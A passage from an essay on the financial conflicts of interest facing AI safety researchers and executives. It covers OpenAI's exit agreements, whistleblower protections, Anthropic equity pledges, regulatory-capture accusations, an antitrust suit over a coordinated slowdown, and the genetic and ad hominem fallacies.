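Some scholars think guardians with too much power are also a danger. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI's board nearly destroyed the company and may have made it less safe, because several safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors. They approve of investors' power to remove Anthropic's trustees, which they expect to deter the trustees from going too far. But that power could also deter trustees from blocking a dangerous model, which would worry anyone who fears that shares tilt decisions toward release.

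### OpenAI's exit agreements

For several years, OpenAI made departing employees' vested equity depend on their not criticizing the company. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that they had to sign an agreement never to criticize OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

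A separation letter, which Hasnain quotes from a later Vox story, gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested "Units", a form of equity. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper on two people whose documents expired after only seven days. When one former employee refused to sign and looked for a lawyer, the company stopped talking about canceling his equity and said it could prevent him from selling it. In a private company, being unable to sell equity can be much the same as losing it.

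Under these terms, the hypothetical evaluator would have risked her whole $10 million by criticizing OpenAI after she left. She would also have known in advance how much she could lose, without having to guess how investors might react.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. *OpenAI Exodus* puts the equity at 85% of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with roughly $350,000.

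Most others seem to have signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from mid-2024, estimates that more than 500 people may have signed, and lists some who had moved to jobs in safety testing or AI policy. Several people on the original list wrote in to say they had never signed. The post also describes the agreement as forbidding anything that might hurt OpenAI's finances. Jacob Hilton argued that this reading was too broad, and that the clause was meant only to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships.

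Beth Barnes, then head of research at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had signed. She wrote in reply that she could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. She had sold her OpenAI shares the year before to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work, and would have sold sooner if the company had offered more chances. OpenAI had not let her donate them. In her experience, what mainly kept researchers from criticizing AI companies was confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over them and their colleagues, and the wish to be neutral experts. This is one person's account, but it suggests that equity was only part of the problem.

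OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's story. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he was embarrassed by the provision, and that he hadn't known about it. Business Insider reported that the provision dated from 2019, according to the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, and that Altman's signature appeared on April 2023 incorporation papers published by Vox. OpenAI also released former staff from the ban on criticism. If it has kept its promise not to take back vested equity, Kokotajlo didn't lose his shares.

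*OpenAI Fallout* expressed doubt at the time that everyone had received the release, and people still under the agreement couldn't say so. Even some who had been released were unsure what they could reveal. One former employee wrote to OpenAI for permission before mentioning that the agreement had existed.

### What whistleblower law has added

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

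California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, includes whistleblower protections, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Connecticut has also passed whistleblower protections, according to Tam in *United States*. New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for AI workers, which Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes. A New York law requiring large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents takes effect on 1 January 2027.

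A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, partly in response to restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies. It would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff. It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, which addresses the complaint in the open letter. Grassley tried to rush it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would also protect whistleblowers.

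Under Grassley's bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could win her job back and twice the pay she had missed, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. For many employees of AI companies, salary is the smaller part of what they would lose, and a court would have to decide how to treat shares that never vested. The bill would not compensate workers for a fall in the share price, and it can't prevent unconscious bias.

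Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Sayidali and colleagues think that almost nobody could prove otherwise and that her former coworkers will have noticed this.

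## The view that shareholders can still do honest safety work

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, where he led a team studying how advanced AI might go wrong. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. In a post about the move, he estimated a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's future. He also wrote that nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He planned to accept Anthropic shares despite these concerns.

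In response to a question from Scholl, who wants companies to pay risk evaluators in cash, Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest is real, especially for leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. Shares can bias someone's estimate of a risk. They can also give her a reason to act against an estimate she knows is right, because a shareholder's interests may differ from the world's.

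Still, he didn't want to turn down that much money casually. He could give some away, and he also wanted to keep some for security, freedom to choose his next job, help for his family and perhaps children. Other Anthropic staff are more confident than he is that their shares do little harm.

### Work that only insiders can do

Carlsmith's main reason for joining Anthropic was that AI companies are unusually well placed to do some kinds of safety work. They can study the newest models, publish demonstrations of alarming behavior and show the rest of the industry good practice. Only Anthropic can decide what goes into Claude's character document. He thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it, though he is less sure than he'd like to be.

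The access Carlsmith gets is a good reason to take the job, but it doesn't explain why he needs the shares. A company could give the same access to someone it paid only in cash, and Carlsmith says that refusing equity would go far toward removing the conflict of interest.

Refusing equity would be expensive. Anthropic doesn't negotiate its offers, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, so a candidate probably can't swap her shares for more salary. One commenter on Scholl's post estimated that equity makes up two-thirds of pay at large AI companies, so she could be giving up that much. Carlsmith worries that if people expect only safety staff to refuse equity, researchers who care about both safety and money will work on making models more capable instead. He isn't sure what the norm should be.

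Access is also less useful if the company ignores what insiders find. Carlsmith is wary of plans that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. Anthropic must approve anything he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He says that if he couldn't write as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

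### People who already have enough money

Drake Thomas, who works on pretraining (the first stage of training a model) at Anthropic, says his shares barely affect his decisions. He has argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and doesn't remember thinking about his shares while doing so. He found it easy to pledge half of them to charity. If wealth motivated his decisions, he says, he would work much harder at reducing his taxes.

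This makes some sense, since a person with $10 million will live much the same way after losing $500,000. The point about taxes is also better evidence than his memory, because it concerns what he does rather than what he notices about himself.

Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and Thomas agreed that readers don't have to take his word for it. He thinks he is biased, but mostly by his friends, his secure and prestigious job, and the appeal of being in the know. He estimates that his shares account for a "tiny tiny fraction" of the pressure on his judgment.

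He may be right about the proportions. But if a researcher's colleagues already bias her, shares that push her the same way don't help, and a company can change how it pays her more easily than it can change her friends. Someone else in the discussion concluded that staff should refuse equity and also plan how to resist the views of the people around them.

How staff have acted when money was at stake is more informative, though hard to interpret. In 2025, Meta approached several Anthropic employees with offers reportedly worth tens of millions of dollars. Amodei refused to match them, arguing that special deals for a few people would be unfair to everyone else, and many employees stayed anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*. So they were not simply taking the highest offer. But staying also proved lucrative, since Anthropic's share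 price rose 4.7-fold between the end of 2025 and the IPO.

Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic over safety in September 2026, two months before the IPO, and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). By leaving, he would have given up any equity that had not vested. He evidently cared about something more than his shares, but he no longer has a say in Anthropic's safety decisions.

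### Facing the same catastrophe as everyone else

Another defense is that an AI catastrophe would kill staff who hold shares along with everyone else. One commenter thought that if people care more about money than human survival, something went wrong long before anyone offered them shares. Carlsmith thinks even a selfish person would probably be better off if the world delayed superintelligence by at least a few years to learn how to make it safe.

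How much a researcher's interest in her own survival protects her judgment depends on how much one finding affects her risk of dying. The evaluator from the previous section owns $10 million in shares and expects to lose $100,000 on average by reporting a flaw. If she would demand $100,000 to accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, then reporting is in her own interest only if keeping quiet would raise her chance of dying by more than that. Very few flaws in a single model are that dangerous to her personally. Many of the harms she tests for, such as an attack on some company's network, would mostly hurt other people.

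She would also have to recognize the danger. Someone replying in the same discussion pointed out that people are still so bad at measuring AI risk that it will rarely be obvious that survival is at stake. Even honorable people tend to rationalize when the danger is that unclear.

Fear of catastrophe can also be a reason to keep building AI. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who says Amodei believes humanity's survival depends on his company building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do. An employee who agrees may think that holding back a model is itself dangerous, a conclusion that also serves a shareholder's financial interest. A former employee quoted in the same article said many staff think it is "responsible" for the company to gain power, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit.

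Carlsmith thinks the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that somebody else might build it anyway, though he adds that people can easily make bad arguments of this kind. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, even if no other company does, and he wishes he were more confident that it would drop out.

### What a pledge does to a financial stake

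Some staff say they hold shares largely to give the money away. Anthropic encourages this by adding its own shares to employees' gifts. Thomas says it adds three dollars' worth for every dollar that relatively early employees give, on up to half of their equity, and one dollar's worth for every dollar that later employees give, on up to a quarter.

About half of the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares to honor pledges made before 30 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

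Carlsmith has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He guesses that many people with similar values should be glad that Anthropic staff, including some who work on safety, accepted their shares. He says this depends on how much they end up donating, and to what.

Pledging shares to charity may well do a lot of good, but it doesn't make the giver indifferent to the share price. Suppose an early employee has $10 million in shares and pledges half. She keeps $5 million, charities are due the other $5 million, and the company adds $15 million for them. The company pays its part in shares, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, so the value of that part also depends on the share price. The total that depends on the price has gone from $10 million to $25 million.

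| | No pledge | Early employee pledges half, 3:1 match | Later employee pledges a quarter, 1:1 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares she keeps | $10 million | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Shares due to charity, including the match | None | $20 million | $5 million |
| Total riding on the price | $10 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| Her own loss if the price falls 5% | $500,000 | $250,000 | $375,000 |
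| Charities' loss if the price falls 5% | None | $1 million | $250,000 |

Her own loss from a 5% fall in the share price has halved to $250,000, but her charities now lose $1 million. Whether she has more reason overall to want a high price depends on how much she cares about those charities. If she values a dollar for them as much as 25 cents for herself, their loss counts as $250,000 to her, and her total is $500,000, the same as before. If she values it at 50 cents, the total is $750,000.

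With a three-to-one match, giving up a dollar puts four dollars in the hands of charities. So the pledge is attractive to her only if she values a charity's dollar at 25 cents or more, which is exactly the point at which her interest in the price stops shrinking. The same is true for the later employee, except that her threshold is 50 cents. Anyone who pledges because she thinks it's a good deal for the causes she cares about therefore comes out with at least as much reason to want a high price as before. (People who pledge out of duty, or because their colleagues do, may be an exception.)

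A researcher who plans to donate the money from her shares may be influenced differently from one who plans to keep it. The concern for others that makes her want to donate should also make her want to stop a dangerous model. But she can look up what her donations would currently be worth, while she can only guess at the harm from the model. She may also be less suspicious of her own motives because the money isn't for her.

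The conflict lasts until the employee sells the shares, and many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027, according to KSL. Thomas believes that many of those who could sell earlier spent the proceeds on exercising more options, because under the tax rules this could greatly increase how much they could give later if the share price rose. Some of the most charitable employees may therefore have reinvested in Anthropic.

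### The stake that staff share

Thomas accepts that pledged shares are still a source of bias, but argues that his own add very little to it. Other employees will give far more than he can, to much the same causes, so he thinks he would have 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if he owned no shares.

Suppose the early employee's pledge and match come to $20 million, and her colleagues are due to give another $1.98 billion to the causes she cares about. A 5% fall in the share price costs those causes $100 million, and only $1 million of that comes from her pledge and match. If she had refused her shares, the fall would still cost the causes $99 million. Thomas is right that refusing the shares would change little, at least for this part of the bias.

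But the 99% figure is a reason to doubt that one person can fix the conflict by giving up her shares. It is also a reason to think the conflict is much larger than her holding, because she has a hundred times as much at stake in the share price as her own pledge suggests. The shared pool probably doesn't bias her a hundred times as much, since she may not feel a fall in it as keenly as a fall in her own savings. Refusing her shares would entirely remove the part of the conflict that comes from the $5 million she keeps for herself.

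The argument also applies to people who own no shares in Anthropic. Thomas thinks most readers of his LessWrong comment are in a similar position, and many of them presumably work on AI safety or fund it. Since they own no shares, they can't remove the conflict by selling.

### Being seen to be unbiased

Thomas once thought seriously about irrevocably committing all his equity to charity, or never taking possession of it. He thought it might be useful in a crisis to have one employee whom outsiders could see was free of financial bias. He decided against it, but thinks the case is stronger for Carlsmith. Another commenter agreed, saying it might one day matter a great deal whether people trust Carlsmith.

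One argument is that a warning is more credible when it costs the person giving it money. This argument works better inside the company, because outsiders often can't tell what is good for the company.

Carlsmith agrees that visible independence is valuable, though he worries more about actual bias. He planned to accept the shares for now, manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, and reconsider if his role or influence changed. This plan is sensible, but it leaves him to judge when his own conflict of interest has become too serious. It has also become harder to follow, since the shares are now worth several times as much as when he joined.

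### Amodei on money and mission

This view depends on the character of the staff. One participant in the discussion of Scholl's post would have been happy for evaluators to hold shares if he were confident they were all incorruptible altruists. Because he wasn't confident of that, he preferred paying them in cash.

Thomas thinks it extremely unlikely that Anthropic's leaders are secretly chasing profit, partly because so many people there quit OpenAI in protest at similar behavior. He finds it more plausible that well-meaning leaders hold biased beliefs or report things selectively in ways that "don't feel internally like deception", which is close to what Scholl fears.

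Amodei has also questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, a source told Mills. Two former employees said the interview question about the stock falling to zero was not always part of the process, although candidates were reporting it by 2025. Fore reports that Amodei has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and says the rich have an obligation to help prevent it. Giving money away may well help with inequality, but as the pledge example shows, it doesn't settle whether a shareholder should be judging risk.

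At the IPO, Amodei said "the most difficult safety work lies ahead of us" and that Anthropic would need to put more of its talent into checking that its systems are safe, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. The company has grown from a small group of safety researchers to more than 5,000 people, and former employees told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. A spokesperson said Anthropic remains true to its vision.

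Carlsmith and Thomas have publicly discussed their conflicts of interest at length, so they are probably not typical of those 5,000. Newer employees, the group Amodei reportedly worries about, also get the smaller match. Even those who pledge enough to get the full match can keep three-quarters of their shares.

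## The view that stakes reward alarm

Scholl, who argues for paying evaluators in cash, assumes that bad safety news makes an AI company less valuable. Many critics of the industry think such news makes the company more valuable. If they are right, a safety researcher who owns shares has a reason to exaggerate risks, and false alarms are a bigger worry than false reassurance.

### How alarm could pay

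The simplest version of this view is that warnings are advertising. A company that warns its model could break into computer networks is also telling customers that the model is skilled with computers. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, many of the industry's most vocal critics think that talk of danger makes AI companies seem more valuable and powerful. On this view, even the warning in Anthropic's prospectus about loss of control is advertising.

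A reputation for caution can also be worth money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then often become more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect, he says. He describes this as a way to make the whole industry safer, and it may well be, but it also means that safety helps Anthropic compete for staff and sales. He adds that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

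A slower race might also be cheaper. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, a response to Amodei's first call for a slowdown, Albergotti (2026) suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A company that wants to spend less on training has a reason to want its rivals to slow down too.

Some of Amodei's critics say almost the opposite, that alarm is bad for business. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained on the *All-In* podcast that Amodei was turning the public against AI, which increases opposition to data centers and creates difficulties for AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reports that Amodei blamed a wider crisis of trust and said the industry had not yet delivered on its promises.

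Alarm could hurt the industry and still help one company. Suppose Anthropic has 30% of a market worth $100 billion, and its warnings shrink the market by a tenth. If the warnings also raise its share to 35%, its sales grow from $30 billion to $31.5 billion, while its rivals' sales fall from $70 billion to $58.5 billion. If its share rises to less than a third, its own sales fall too. So warnings that shrink the market increase the company's sales only if they also raise its share enough, either by moving customers toward it or by leading to rules that hold its rivals back.

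### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described how such rules come about in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. His example was laws in the American South that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't need to have any contact with each other.

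Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a few approved companies from startups and open-source software. He thinks bootleggers usually win because they are more cynical and better at working the system. As an example, he cites the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the biggest banks were bigger.

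Andreessen adds that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks or activist groups pay them to attack AI. This extends the suspicion to safety researchers who own no shares. The same reasoning would also cast suspicion on almost everyone who is paid to study a danger, including people who study earthquakes.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation on social media in October 2023. He said Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were lobbying heavily to capture AI regulation, and that researchers who warned of extinction were giving them ammunition. He feared a handful of companies would end up controlling the technology. In November 2025 he made the charge about a specific safety finding, Anthropic's report that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to carry out attacks. When a US senator reacted with alarm, LeCun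 replied that the senator was being played by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence.

Yandle's model explains why a rule might pass, but not whether the rule is good. Sunday closing laws could have both reduced drunkenness and enriched bootleggers. The model also gives no way to tell which group a person belongs to, and Amodei could belong to both.

### David Sacks and regulatory capture

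Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of it on 14 October 2025, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He was responding to a published talk in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks said the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly to blame for a rush of state laws that was hurting startups.

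Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring profile, quotes Sacks as saying in May 2025 that job losses and an AI beyond human control are legitimate things to worry about. But he complained that Anthropic hyped these risks far beyond the evidence, and he suspected an agenda.

The main law in dispute was SB 53, California's frontier AI law. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) answered that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. That is a good reason not to harm startups that build products on Claude, but it is less reassuring for startups that train competing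 models, since a rule that held them back could bring Claude more customers.

Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI reportedly tried to pressure the bill's supporters with legal threats. If the law had favored big companies, OpenAI and the others should have wanted it too.

By late 2026 that argument had weakened, because the big companies were asking for regulation together. Hassabis had proposed a body modeled on FINRA, the industry-run organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices known for long queues, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China raced ahead.

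On 30 November Amodei published his outline for a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside the companies, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks again called this regulatory capture. He argued that the costs of complying are fixed, so big companies can absorb them, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses that use many small custom models can't.

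Suppose complying costs every company $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, so it would pay 0.03% of its revenue. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay 4%, which is 130 times Anthropic's percentage, and one with $50 million would pay 40%. An exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million would spare the smallest company but not the middle one, which has just grown large enough to be a serious competitor. Lawfare notes that startups dispute how well such thresholds protect them.

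Much therefore depends on which companies the law covers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs, a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The leading models take about 10²⁷, so the cutoff would cover a model trained with a hundredth of their computing power. As computing gets cheaper, more companies would cross it. This is probably his best point, but legislators could address it by raising the cutoff or adding a revenue test. Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the biggest companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

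Exempting small developers also leaves a gap, because people can download some of their models and strip out the safeguards. But a law that covers these models looks like an attack on Anthropic's competitors. In a hostile opinion piece, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) argues that Anthropic's business depends on keeping models closed and expensive, and that models anyone can download are its worst nightmare. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for such models.

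Two other parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the charge well. A company that wanted a protective law would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that comply from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei rejecting both. Mowshowitz worries more that the rules would be too weak. He doesn't know how to write a requirement for risk reports that companies couldn't game, and says Anthropic already produces one document for SB 53 and another "for real". Weak rules would also benefit the big companies, by letting them look regulated without changing much.

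Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, accepts that rules favor large companies to some extent. Restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The same could be true of AI, though training a leading model costs far more than opening a restaurant, so few new companies can try.

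*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported in September that Sacks had also asked why the companies need government permission to slow down. Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own, delaying releases and putting off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, which is why Amodei wants a rule for everyone. It could be illegal for the companies to agree on one privately.

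### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

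The plaintiffs allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement in public. Amodei published his first essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it the same day. The alleged harm, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), is that customers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would force them to. The complaint traces the coordination back to a July statement signed by senior employees of several companies, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*.

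The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. According to the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous." The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

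Some statements by the companies' leaders could help the plaintiffs. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, which suggests he saw a legal risk. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin the work. But agreeing with an essay on social media is much weaker than promising to delay a product, and the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies actually made an agreement. As of early December, there were no reports of a ruling.

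The suit describes a way to profit from alarm without any new law. If all four companies cite danger and slow down together, each can spend less on the race without falling behind. The plaintiffs don't dismiss the danger, though. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the best-known attempt to give a warning that could not be attributed to financial motives. He had spent three years in pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he chose for its safety reputation. He moved to safety research a week before he quit, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

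Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reported that the whistleblower left after four months with no shares, because Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. His first shares would have vested at about the time of the IPO. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

Coxon held no Anthropic shares, so he was not trying to raise their price, though this rules out only one motive for one person. There is also good evidence that he meant what he said, since saying it left him worse off.

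His OpenAI shares complicate this slightly. If warnings advertise a product, saying that OpenAI is racing toward superintelligence might make those shares more valuable. But Altman put off OpenAI's listing within days of the post, mainly because of safety concerns. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or merely hastened the announcement of a delay already planned. Either way, a former employee who wanted to sell OpenAI shares would hardly have welcomed the delay.

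Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence that he is right, since a person can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure. His warning was therefore a forecast about a race, and outsiders can't check it as they could a test result.

It also can't settle the motives of people who stayed, though Coxon did offer some testimony about them. In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound sensible in the press, and admit their fears in private. If alarm paid as well as the critics think, they would have little reason to sound less alarmed in public. A critic could answer that moderate alarm is the most profitable, because it impresses customers without frightening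 regulators into banning the product. That may be true, but the theory would then fit both loud and quiet warnings, which makes it hard to test.

Some who stayed have publicly given estimates of the risk that few companies would want in their advertising. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, unless regulation gets stronger or the companies slow down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%.

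Wilcox suspects that Coxon's warning was less spontaneous than it looked, because a communications firm was reportedly seeking interviews for him. The firm's involvement shows that Coxon wanted an audience. Who paid the firm would matter more, but Wilcox doesn't say.

### What the critics own

Many of the people who call the warnings self-serving also have money in AI. Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and kept many of his investments when he joined the White House. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless they receive a waiver on the grounds that the interest is too small to be likely to compromise their work. Sacks received two such waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the first, he and his firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related investments, of which at least $85 million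 was his own.

A New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His holdings may have changed since. Sacks rejected the article, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules. A waiver makes the work legal but does not remove the conflict of interest.

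Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI, Musk's xAI, many startups that build on AI, and the French company Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download. It has also helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also backed the group. In November 2026 he co-wrote a memo with Altman calling for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become.

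When LeCun made his first accusation, Meta was giving away its Llama models and stood to lose from restrictions on open-source AI. He has since left to start his own AI company. Financial interests do not make LeCun wrong about regulation or Amodei wrong about danger. LeCun also held his views on open research for years before he started a company.

404 Media wrote that the charge of regulatory capture would be far more compelling if it didn't come from Sacks and Musk, who it said had found a better way to shape AI policy in their own favor by working for the president. Musk owned an AI company both when he sided with Sacks in the October 2025 quarrel and when he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown eleven months later, so his stake alone can't explain both positions.

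The critics' financial interests are in one respect clearer than Amodei's. An investor with stakes in hundreds of startups gains from light regulation in almost any circumstances, and Sacks and Andreessen have argued for it. Amodei's fortune depends mostly on one company, and people still dispute whether his warnings make that company richer or poorer.

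## What an author's interest tells you about the argument

Sacks, Andreessen, LeCun and Amodei all have money in AI, and a reader who ignored everyone with a financial stake would have few well-informed people left to listen to. Some people think readers shouldn't sort authors by financial interest at all, because an argument about AI safety is sound or unsound whoever makes it, and asking who profits distracts from asking whether the argument is right.

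### Two fallacies

Logic textbooks partly support this view. The working definition of a fallacy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* is an argument that seems better than it is. The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. *Arguments X*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of disbelieving a radio report about tax cuts because the station leans liberal. Dismissing a method for making models more honest only because OpenAI paid for the research would be the same mistake.

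The closely related circumstantial ad hominem (Latin for "to the person") means rejecting someone's position on the grounds that it rests on self-interest rather than good evidence. In the encyclopedia's example, a factory owner's studies show that his pollution is within the legal limit. People may reject the studies as self-serving, but the studies could still be sound.

David Sacks's argument that fixed compliance costs hurt small companies most is a similar case. He held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI, but anyone who does the arithmetic gets the same result. According to the textbook chapter, accepting a claim because of who makes it is the same fallacy as rejecting it for that reason, so it would be a mistake to believe Jacob Coxon's forecast just because he gave up his Anthropic shares.

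An idea's history can still be worth knowing. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Alice Crary (2026) wrote that longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's very long-term future should be a moral priority, grew out of Silicon Valley discussions. She also wrote that technology billionaires fund the institutes where its defenders work. If she had concluded from this that longtermism is false, she would have committed the genetic fallacy.

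Instead she made a separate case against longtermism. She argued that longtermists add up wellbeing across everyone who will ever live, so they must prefer an enormous population with barely tolerable lives to a smaller one with good lives. A longtermist could answer that longtermism doesn't require adding up wellbeing in this way. Neither argument depends on who funded what, though the money may help explain why so many people have heard of longtermism.

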